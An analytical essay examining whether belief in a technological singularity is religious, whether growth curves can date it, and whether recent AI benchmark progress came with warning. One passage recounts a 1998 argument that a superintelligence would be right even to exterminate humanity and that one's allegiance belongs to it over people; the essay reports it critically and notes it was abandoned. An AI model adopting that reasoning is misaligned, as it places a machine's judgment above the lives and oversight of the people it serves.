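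In *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, Joi Ito, a former head of the MIT Media Lab, called the notion of the singularity a religion created mostly by people who had designed computing systems. In a related manifesto, he described this "new religion" as the natural outcome of a belief in endless exponential growth. He compared such growth to cancer, because healthy cells regulate their growth. Cegłowski quotes Ito as saying that many of the young men building AI hope it will spare them the messy business of politics.

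The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He debated Kurzweil that year at a Singularity Summit in San Jose and thought of the audience as a harmless cult. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) no longer finds it funny. ChatGPT took him by surprise, and some of the world's richest men, who are close to the American government, now hold some version of the belief.

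Horgan recommends *More Everything Forever* (2025), by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. Becker examines whether superintelligence, immortality and the colonisation of space are feasible, whether anyone should want them, and what their promoters want. The book helped Horgan to see the cult as an outgrowth of capitalism, with leaders who want more life and territory as well as more money. This criticism of their pursuit of power could be true whether or not the belief is religious.

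Critics who call belief in the singularity a religion may mean that it comes from Christian teaching about the end of the world, that it follows the same pattern as such teaching, that people hold it because they are afraid to die, or that nothing could refute it. Cegłowski combines several of these claims within a few lines. He lists the attributes that a superintelligence shares with God, remarks that committed atheists can now have the comforts of faith, and adds that such beliefs are hard to uproot. Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, and some would undermine the idea much more than others.

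### Where the idea comes from

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2010) makes a detailed case that belief in the singularity has a religious origin. He uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean popular science that promises immortality through uploading, or copying a person's mind into a machine. His main examples are two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, and concludes that the modern beliefs result from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture.

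Similarity between texts alone can't prove that one group took its ideas from the other. Two groups who don't want to die may each imagine living for ever independently. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots, though he thinks the connection is clear in hindsight. Kurzweil gives him some more direct evidence, having called his own work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. But most of the writers Geraci studied reject the existence of God.

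Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Russian Orthodox thinker of the nineteenth century, is an earlier case in which the religious source is explicit. He wanted humanity to use science to bring back its dead. Futurismic's blog post *Singularity linkage* mentions Stross's interest in him, but showing that he influenced Moravec or Kurzweil would require tracing who had read what.

Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence, because Japan has advanced robotics and different religions. In Shinto, the sacred can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. Shinto priests often performed rites when factories installed their first industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Japanese religion thus made robots welcome in ordinary life without promising that they would free people from their bodies. This suggests that building robots does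 not automatically lead people to expect an apocalypse. But Japan is only one country, and Geraci does not measure how many people in either culture expect a singularity. He calls the research on Japan tentative and says it needs considerably more data.

Much of Geraci's other evidence is about how far the ideas have spread. In his survey of robot enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. He recruited them through robots.net and similar places, so they may not be typical. People can also read a book without believing it. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed such claims before. He also quotes Lanier's 2010 remark that singularity books are as common in computer-science departments as "Rapture images are in an evangelical bookstore".

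Geraci sometimes counts almost any attention to the singularity as influence. He cites a special report on it in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, although most of the report's contributors thought the singularity impossible or at best far off. His political evidence is stronger. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a bill to fund nanotechnology, and in 2007 a congressional committee discussed the singularity in a report. William Sims Bainbridge, who directed a programme at the National Science Foundation, was a founding member of a group that hoped to make uploading possible. When Kurzweil's Singularity University opened, more than 1,200 people applied for 40 places in its first graduate programme.

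If Geraci is right about the origin, he has explained why Western audiences find the idea appealing, but he has not shown that it is false. He says his concern about its influence applies whether or not the predictions are accurate. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single, extremely dense beginning. Some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it resembled the creation story in Genesis, but later observations supported it. A belief's origin matters most when little else supports the belief. Good's argument that machines could design better machines has no premise about God or heaven, and anyone can examine its steps.

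### The fear of death

The promise of immortality suggests a simpler source than Christianity, since people of every religion and none would like to avoid dying. Moravec described the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" as the worst thing about a person's death. Cegłowski counts four ways in which a superintelligence is supposed to prevent it or undo it:

- It could invent medicine that keeps the body young.
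- It could scan people's brains, so that they live on in a computer.
- It could reconstruct the dead from records and other people's memories.
- If the present world is already a simulation, someone might persuade whoever runs it to restore the dead from a backup.

Horgan suggests that no other belief system offers so many kinds of supposedly scientific immortality. He says he would find Kurzweil's longing to live for ever almost endearing if the movement were less arrogant and less powerful.

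Fear of death may well explain part of Kurzweil's enthusiasm, but it explains many other people's views poorly. Good's argument does not depend on anyone living for ever. The people Cegłowski attacks worry that a superintelligence will kill them, so their belief seems unlikely to comfort them. In 2019 the anthropologist Beth Singler, who had done fieldwork among transhumanists and groups concerned with the singularity, described despair among them as well as hope. One might answer that religions have a hell as well as a heaven, but if comfort and terror both confirm the explanation, it can explain any believer.

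If Kurzweil badly wants to live to 2045, that is a reason to give less weight to his certainty about the date, but it doesn't make his data any better or worse. Brin seems to have let a good reason to hope for a singularity replace some of the evidence that one would happen. He wrote that he expected one because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He was worried about civilisation more than about his own death, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that he thought only a rapid growth in wisdom could save it.

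### The pattern of an apocalypse

Whatever its cause, the likeness that Geraci found is extensive.

| | Ancient apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, forgetful and mortal |
| What will end it | God will soon defeat evil | Technology will soon overcome the body |
| Where people will live | In a new kingdom free of evil | In cyberspace |
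| What they will be like | They will have glorified, angelic bodies | They will be software, in robotic and later virtual bodies |
| What happens to the dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them in great detail |
| Why it must happen | God has planned it | Evolution leads to it |

Sympathisers have also noticed the likeness to religion. Broderick (2012) wondered whether the third millennium might bring "some secular mix of both" the Apocalypse and the second coming of Christ.

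The match is close partly because Geraci concentrated on the writers who fit best. Even within his group, the engineer Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Many apocalypses save only a chosen few, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil would include even the dead. Benford came closer to the traditional picture in 1998, when he predicted that most of humanity would not take part. Vinge fits less well. He expected a transformation soon but did not promise that it would save anybody.

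Cegłowski says the belief also has a god, a superintelligence that would be all-powerful and all-knowing, and either benevolent or a devil depending on how well its programmers had done their work. He calls this "a clever hack", because atheists can have a god by planning to build one. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, who trained as humanist clergy, recalls that his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, made much the same point as a joke. Wine liked to say that there was no God, but that he had never said there wouldn't be one in the future. A machine of this kind would still need energy and have to obey the laws of physics, so "all-powerful" is an exaggeration, though those limits might make little difference to the people it ruled.

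Whether the pattern makes the belief a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, clearly meets that definition, but so might much science fiction and the debate about animal rights. Geraci says scholars must treat transhumanism as a religious movement that could compete with traditional religions for members. He cites a 2008 article by Amarnath Amarasingam, who studied futurology as a "new religious movement", the term scholars of religion often prefer to "cult". The groups generally describe themselves as philosophical or scientific. Bainbridge expected technology to drive religion out, because technology would give people real rewards where religion offers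 only psychological compensation.

People have announced the end of the world many times and have so far been wrong. That record is a better reason to doubt the singularity than calling belief in it a religion. Cegłowski calls judging a belief this way the outside view. He imagines visitors in strange robes who make a faultless case that a UFO is coming, and says that a listener's experience of cults should count for more than a failure to refute the visitors. He took part of the idea from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man found one crackpot history after another convincing until he noticed that they contradicted each other. People who cannot reliably judge such arguments do better to ask how often similar arguments have been right.

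It is hard to decide what counts as the same kind. Cegłowski opened the talk with the physicists of 1945 who wondered whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They too considered an imminent end of the world, yet he calls their concern legitimate, and he trusts their answer because they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate it. Unlike the people in robes, they could check whether they were right. By his own account, then, a fear can have the pattern of an apocalypse and still deserve a serious answer.

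Cegłowski also objects to how the belief affects people who hold it. If they think trillions of future lives depend on superintelligence, nothing else seems worth working on, not even poverty in California. He says communist authorities made the same argument when they told people to put up with shortages until the world was fixed. This is a serious objection to using the singularity as an excuse to neglect present problems, but it doesn't make a singularity any less likely.

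### Whether anything could refute it

The most damaging accusation is that nothing could count against the belief, because such a belief would not be a forecast at all. Cegłowski compares worry about AI risk to string theory, which critics accuse of making no testable predictions. He says both are fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was a fair description of much of the subject in 2016. Since then, researchers have begun to measure some of the quantities the argument depends on, such as the returns to research, but their estimates are too uncertain to settle the argument.

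A belief that a singularity will come one day, with no date and no signs beforehand, cannot be refuted, because there is always more time. Good and Vinge both risked being wrong by naming dates, and Good's has already passed. Some of the best-known predictions can therefore be refuted, but the accusation of irrefutability could still be true of believers who replace every missed date with a later one.

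The comparison to religion is also more plausible when people say that a singularity must happen. Lanier complained that "cybernetic eschatology", a doctrine about how history ends, treated the future as predestined. Geraci reports that Kurzweil derives exponential progress from a general law about orderly systems, and that Hugo de Garis thinks the laws of physics may make supremely intelligent machines inevitable. People who hold such views can treat any setback as a delay.

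Kurzweil replies that his predictions come from data and that his critics mistakenly extrapolate in straight lines. Anybody can check the data, but the point about straight lines does not answer every critic. In the 2008 debate, Horgan pointed to areas such as cancer and schizophrenia, where he thought science had made little or no headway.

Horgan's argument has a similar weakness. He wrote in 2025 that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer since the debate, but unless he says what would count as a breakthrough, no result can prove him wrong, including the fall of about a third in the US cancer death rate since the early 1990s.

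In 2016 the philosopher Luciano Floridi described both believers in the singularity and their opponents in religious terms. He thought that evidence could not shift the faith of the believers, who had chosen the name "Singularitarians" for themselves. Mark Potts coined the term in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept, and it later came to mean an activist who works to bring the singularity about. Floridi called the opponents "AItheists" because they were just as sure that no computer could ever think. He himself considered true AI logically possible but utterly implausible, a forecast that could also turn out to be wrong.

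### "It is the Will of God"

The unpredictability thesis is the part of the singularity idea most open to the charge that it is religious. In the remarks that Broderick passed on in 1998, Sandberg called the transcension, in which people become something completely different, the most dangerous version of the idea because it was so overwhelming. He said that many discussions of it stopped when someone declared that "we cannot predict anything" about the world afterwards, just as believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He thought it also made many people feel helpless, because they saw the singularity as destiny.

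Hanson repeated the comparison and applied it to Vinge's word "unknowable". He wrote that the word had become a mental block and that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyse what would come after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

Sandberg was complaining about people who claim to know nothing about the future and use that to end the conversation, whereas the writers Geraci studied claim to know a great deal about it, down to what sort of bodies people will have.

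It isn't religious to say that something can't be predicted, such as next week's lottery numbers. The claim that the singularity can't be predicted starts to resemble faith when someone is sure that the unknowable outcome will be good, or uses its unknowability to protect a belief from criticism.

Yudkowsky, still a teenager, came close to doing both in his contribution to the 1998 discussion. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. If the choice was between "Us or Them", he wrote, "I'm with Them." He claimed that almost every intelligent race in the universe either went through a singularity or died out, and he called the singularity's last stage "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn". He said he did not know whether it would improve mortals or take them apart for their atoms.

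He refused to say what life would be like after the singularity, answering only "Mu", but when he asked whether it was a good thing, he answered "Yes". He reasoned that beings more intelligent than people would be better at working out what is ultimately good and at bringing it about. If they exterminated you, they would have reasons so compelling that you would agree with them if you were equally intelligent. They would also have thought of any rational objection. On this view, nothing a superintelligence did could show that it was bad, even if it killed everyone.

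The main weakness, which Yudkowsky himself pointed out, is his assumption that moral questions have true answers that intelligence can discover. If they do not, he wrote, he could be "suicidally wrong". He also needed to assume that superintelligent beings would act on the good once they had found it, but someone who says he cannot model the singularity has little basis for predicting that.

He did not hold this view for long. In 2000 he co-founded an institute to bring the singularity about sooner, but within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not automatically make a machine benevolent. He then turned to how to build one that would be. He still expected superintelligence to arrive, but he could no longer answer every question about it with "Mu", because he now worried about what it might do.

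## Whether a date can be read from growth curves

The date of one singularity forecast has just passed. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to almost two thousand years of population estimates and found that the world's population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The paper had nothing to do with intelligent machines, but people have since tried to date the technological singularity in much the same way, by extending a growth curve.

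### The doomsday curve

Biologists usually assume that animals multiply more slowly as they become more crowded, because they compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature, so growth per head rises with the number of people:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants. From 24 estimates of world population, the last of them for 1958, the authors obtained a k of 0.99 and the formula

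N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The formula was typically out by about 7 per cent, and they gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. Because k is close to 1, growth is nearly proportional to the square of the population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

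The table compares their formula with the United Nations' current estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. The economist Javier Birchenall points out that the formula was more accurate than the standard demographic projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. His essay for *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Population began to fall below the formula's predictions around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

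The growth rate fell behind the formula much sooner than the total did. The formula requires annual growth of 1.5 per cent in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 2.7 per cent in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s it was below what the formula required. Comparing growth rates could therefore have shown that the forecast was failing some fifteen years before comparing totals could.

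DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts today's population at around 8.3 billion and reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates. The UN figures in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) show a projected peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and an average of about 2.2 children per woman. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that stopping population growth would require cutting the average family to just over two children. The average is now close to that, though probably not because of their paper in *Science*.

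It is hard to tell how seriously the authors meant the date. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and 13 November was his birthday. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that the authors had first planned for humanity to "choke" to death, then changed this to "squeezed". When critics attacked the article, von Foerster defended it without admitting to a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, complains that Birchenall overlooked the irony, because the authors expected some form of regulation to stop the growth. Rocha is probably right about their intention, but the curve still deserves a serious test because it fitted the data well and textbooks usually repeated it at face value into the 1980s.

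On the day itself, researchers gathered in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference". Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that many of them had AI in mind, and that they discussed whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Frightening forecasts about the ozone layer, for example, had led governments to act. Von Foerster's article may also have been a useful warning, but that doesn't make its date more accurate.

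Birchenall argues that the prediction failed because von Foerster assumed the demographic conditions of his own time were permanent. Birchenall calculates that someone extending Neolithic trends from 200 BCE would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years allowed for scatter around the curve but not for a change in how people live.

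Later researchers have fitted the curve again with better data. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms that growth was hyperbolic and puts the singular date at 2030, but its model avoids the singularity and has population peak that year, half a century before the UN expects. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. Before that, growth began as a slow exponential and gradually sped up. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) argues that von Foerster's doomsday formula best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era, but that a reversed pattern has replaced it over the last six decades. On all three accounts, the formula describes only one period of history.

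A curve can also fit well and give the wrong date because it is only an approximation. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) starts from a law in which growth per head is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population and K is the strength of the feedback. It derives the hyperbola by replacing e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky, which is almost equal to it while Ky is small. Near the singular date, Ky is no longer small. Suppose that Ky starts at 0.1 and that growth per head would be 1 without feedback. Population then triples after 0.93 units of time under the approximation and after 0.92 under the full law, a difference too small to detect in historical population estimates. Yet the approximation puts the blow-up at 2.40 and the full law puts it at 1.82, about a quarter sooner.

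### Kurzweil's dates and the knee of the curve

Kurzweil extrapolates computing power instead of population. His law of accelerating returns holds that evolution, in which he includes technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. His main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy, from the mechanical calculators of about 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. As one kind of machine approached its limits, engineers moved to another, and the trend continued. In a 2001 essay, he expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

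In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains would perform 10²⁶. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. The machines bought in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he set the singularity in 2045. He also predicted that a machine would be able to pass as a person in a demanding conversation by 2029, because he expected cheap enough hardware by about 2020 and allowed most of another decade for the software. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

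Kurzweil chose the factor of a billion. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a billionfold increase takes thirty years. The same trend would have given a date of 2015 if he had defined the singularity as the point when machines equalled all human brains, and 2055 if he had required a factor of a trillion.

He had to choose a threshold because an exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil often refers to a "knee", where the curve seems to turn from nearly flat to nearly vertical, but its position depends on where the chart ends. On a chart running from 2000 to 2030, a quantity that doubles every year seems to take off in about 2026, when it reaches a twentieth of the chart's height. If we extend the chart to 2050, the knee moves to about 2046. It always appears four or five doublings before the right-hand edge. On a logarithmic scale, the same data form a straight line with no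 knee.

The reason is that

2^(t+s) = 2^s · 2^t

Moving s years along a curve that doubles every year is the same as multiplying its height by 2^s, so every part of the curve has the same shape.

Kurzweil also believes that the rate of exponential growth is growing exponentially. The resulting curve, such as e^(e^t), eventually outruns any ordinary exponential, but it too has a finite value at every date. Von Foerster's hyperbola reaches infinity at a particular date, which stays the same however one draws the axes. A growth curve can supply a date that the forecaster did not choose only if it reaches infinity at a finite date.

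### What economists found in world output

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output also grew this way from the year 1 to 1973, following a curve proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)², where t₀ is the singular date. This curve is even steeper near its end than von Foerster's. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* combines population with economic and financial indices and puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. This range does not overlap with von Foerster's, although both are based on the acceleration of human history. According to the paper, real limits should smooth out the infinity, and humanity may already have entered the transition.

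Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted a series of exponentials to estimates of world output over two million years, calling each period of steady growth a mode. Output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial age. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first change and 60 times faster at the second. Another change of this size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson's own fits allowed for a doubling time of only days.

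Output had grown a few hundredfold in each mode before the next one took over. If the pattern continued, a new mode might appear within a century. Hanson said that his evidence suggested this only weakly, which is fair, because he was generalising from two changes. Growth never becomes infinite in his model, so a new mode would be a singularity only in the sense of a sudden change in the growth rate.

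David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much uncertainty the accidents of history add to such a forecast. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted an equation to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the equation, growth depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks. A plague or a prosperous century changes the size of the economy, so it also affects all later growth. The equation therefore produces a range of possible futures, and in half of them output reaches infinity by 2047.

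Roodman thought the infinity showed that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could either surge or collapse. He did not believe the infinity itself would occur. He also noticed that recent growth had been slower than his equation predicted. Population growth had likewise become slower than von Foerster's formula predicted, which is a reason to distrust the date of 2047.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus avoided such long extrapolations and asked what modern statistics should already show if computers were about to make growth explode. An economy's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their size. If computing makes up 5 per cent of the economy and grows by 30 per cent a year, it adds only 1.5 percentage points to overall growth. The whole economy can grow anywhere near as fast as computing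 only if computing's share of it rises. That share rises only if people and firms readily replace other things with computing as it gets cheaper.

Nordhaus tested this for both consumers and producers, checking, for example, whether productivity was accelerating and whether a growing share of national income went to owners of capital instead of workers. Most of the results were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be roughly a century away.

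His data mostly predate the recent AI boom, so someone should repeat the tests. The tests are more useful than a long extrapolation because they check for a mechanism that has to operate before growth can explode. Davidson, who later co-wrote the estimates of returns to research, also preferred to argue from a mechanism. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he defined explosive growth as output rising by at least 30 per cent a year. He thought it could well happen this century if AI replaced most human labour, but gave little weight to the date in Roodman's extrapolation.

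### Doubts about the data and the choice of curve

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so economic historians usually estimate it by multiplying an uncertain population figure by an income close to subsistence. The ancient output record is therefore mostly the population record again, and the two hyperbolas do not confirm each other independently. In a 2020 essay, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that these figures are too unreliable to show whether growth sped up steadily over thousands of years. Growth may have stayed slow until the Industrial Revolution and then sped up once. If so, the hyperbola is a smooth curve fitted to a single jump, and the date when it goes to infinity has no meaning.

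There is better evidence for the feedback that von Foerster assumed. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, which covered Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. One would expect this order if more people have more ideas. Four regions are too few to show how strong the effect is, though, and any predicted date depends on its strength.

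Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argues that Kurzweil mistakes the lower half of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis collected lists of the major milestones in the history of the universe, and Kurzweil used them as evidence of acceleration. Modis's analysis put the fastest change near the end of the twentieth century, with milestones coming further apart afterwards. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to begin its own before the old one levels off. Modis replies that the series of S-curves must itself level off.

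Neither can tell from the curve so far whether growth will level off, because the early part of an S-curve is almost exponential. When a quantity has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 5 per cent lower than at the start, and ordinary errors in the data would hide the difference. Modis also has to decide what counts as a milestone, and a different list could change the date of his peak.

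Chislenko also suggested in his 1998 commentary that people naturally pay most attention to quantities that are "just about to peak", because those are the hottest trends of the moment. He recalled that people had watched the population explosion until it slowed, then plotted energy consumption until it slowed too, and then the expansion into space. By 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed. To show how little a projection means without a mechanism, he mentioned working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

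Population fits Chislenko's remark very well. Von Foerster published his prediction in 1960, and UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who dates the peak in growth to the early 1960s. An S-curve rises most steeply at its midpoint, so a forecaster who picks whatever is rising fastest will often pick something that is about to slow. But Chislenko also expected people to lose interest in computing soon, and computing power has kept growing for another 28 years. His remark is a reason to distrust a forecaster's choice of curve, but it isn't evidence that growth on a particular curve is about to slow.

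### Replacing children with machines

Defenders of the long curves attribute the end of the acceleration to falling birth rates. *1960* (Alexander, 2019), which says "the singularity was cancelled" that year, describes a loop in which more people produced better technology, and better technology supported more people. From the 1960s, the second step began to fail because richer families had fewer children. Output kept growing, but the number of people who could have new ideas no longer kept pace with it.

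In the simplest version of this account, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. If that number rises in step with output, growth accelerates and the equation gives a date at which output becomes infinite. If the number stays fixed, growth is exponential and there is no such date. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers, because a firm could buy more computers and run artificial scientists on them instead of waiting for children to be born and educated.

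This is a good answer to the claim that the slowdown of the 1960s ruled out renewed acceleration. It depends on AI doing nearly all of a researcher's work and on returns to research being high enough. The estimates described earlier do not settle whether the returns are that high.

But even if AI restores the feedback, the old curves cannot give a date, because the date depends on when the feedback returns and how fast output is growing by then. When the yearly increase in output is proportional to the square of output, the time left before the equation reaches infinity is 1 divided by the growth rate. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so if AI restored the feedback today, the equation would reach infinity in about 33 years. If growth had already risen to 10 per cent when the feedback returned, ten years would be left. If such AI took twenty years longer to build, either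 date would be roughly twenty years later.

A forecaster would therefore need to know when machines will be able to do a researcher's work, what that work will cost, and how fast firms can build the computers needed. The history of population and output can show that growth has accelerated before and suggest how it might again, but it contains none of those three numbers, because until now the only way to get more researchers was to raise and educate them.

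## Whether recent AI progress came with warning

Tests of AI systems give more direct evidence than economic history does about when machines will do a researcher's work, but they cover only a few years. Average scores across many tests have risen steadily enough that a forecaster could have predicted them by extending a straight line, while scores on some individual tests have jumped from near zero to near perfect within months.

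### Lines that one could extend

Epoch AI combines the results of 37 tests, or benchmarks, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No one benchmark covers the whole period, because each soon becomes too easy for new models. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. It finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. In that month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

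A forecaster who extended a straight line through Epoch's scores in August 2025 would have done very well. A line from o1-mini, the first reasoning model on Epoch's list, at 136.6 through GPT-5 at 150 rises by 14.8 points a year and reaches 162.4 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. The match is partly luck, since Epoch thinks Fable 5's score could be off by about three points either way. It also relies on Epoch's later estimates of the old scores.

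The same method would have failed if she had used it in June 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until that spring and by about 15 points a year afterwards. At the old rate, the best model of November 2026 would have scored about 149, slightly below GPT-5. The actual best, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174. Nothing in the earlier scores showed that progress was about to speed up. Somebody who knew what the companies were trying out might have guessed it, but they would have been relying on a judgement about reasoning models rather than extrapolating from the scores.

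Fable 5.2 may be a sign that progress is speeding up again. It came out on 9 November, roughly four months before the line through o1-mini and GPT-5 would have reached its score. The line was at about 169 that day. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that Fable 5.2 beat the trend but call it "just one data point". Revisions to the scores are another reason for caution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 in the November brief, a change more than half as large as Fable 5.2's lead over the line.

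METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a large set of software and research tasks and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

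*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

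These figures describe the same history but lead to very different forecasts. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. If the best horizon doubled every 196 days, it would be about 19 hours a year later. If it doubled every 89 days, it would be about 92 hours, or more than two working weeks. A forecaster who agreed that progress was a smooth exponential could still not have known which of these to expect.

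The trend also applies mostly to software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same pattern in other domains, using data that METR considered less robust. Horizons in mathematics and science had grown at similar or faster rates. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter, and self-driving cars had improved much more slowly.

### Scores that jumped

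ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzles that resemble video games. Nobody explains the rules, so the player has to work them out by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI scored 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

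Astra's figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 per cent, which the model reached on the same day with a different harness that manages memory in ways OpenAI designed. The 37-point difference depended on the software around the model, so the lower figure is fairer to compare with the March results.

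FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. A correct solution gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the errors may have lowered the earlier scores, but they can't account for most of the rise.

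Companies also report individual achievements that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating a curve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the new model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began work on a formal proof in 2024 with five years of funding.

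### How a smooth ability produces a jump

The steady trend lines and the sudden jumps can both be real, because most benchmarks score only the finished answer. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and success on one step doesn't affect the next. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes the task 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95 per cent per step, it finishes 60 per cent of the time.

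| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the model was not improving while its accuracy on each step rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The later gains, though smaller on each step, would look like a breakthrough.

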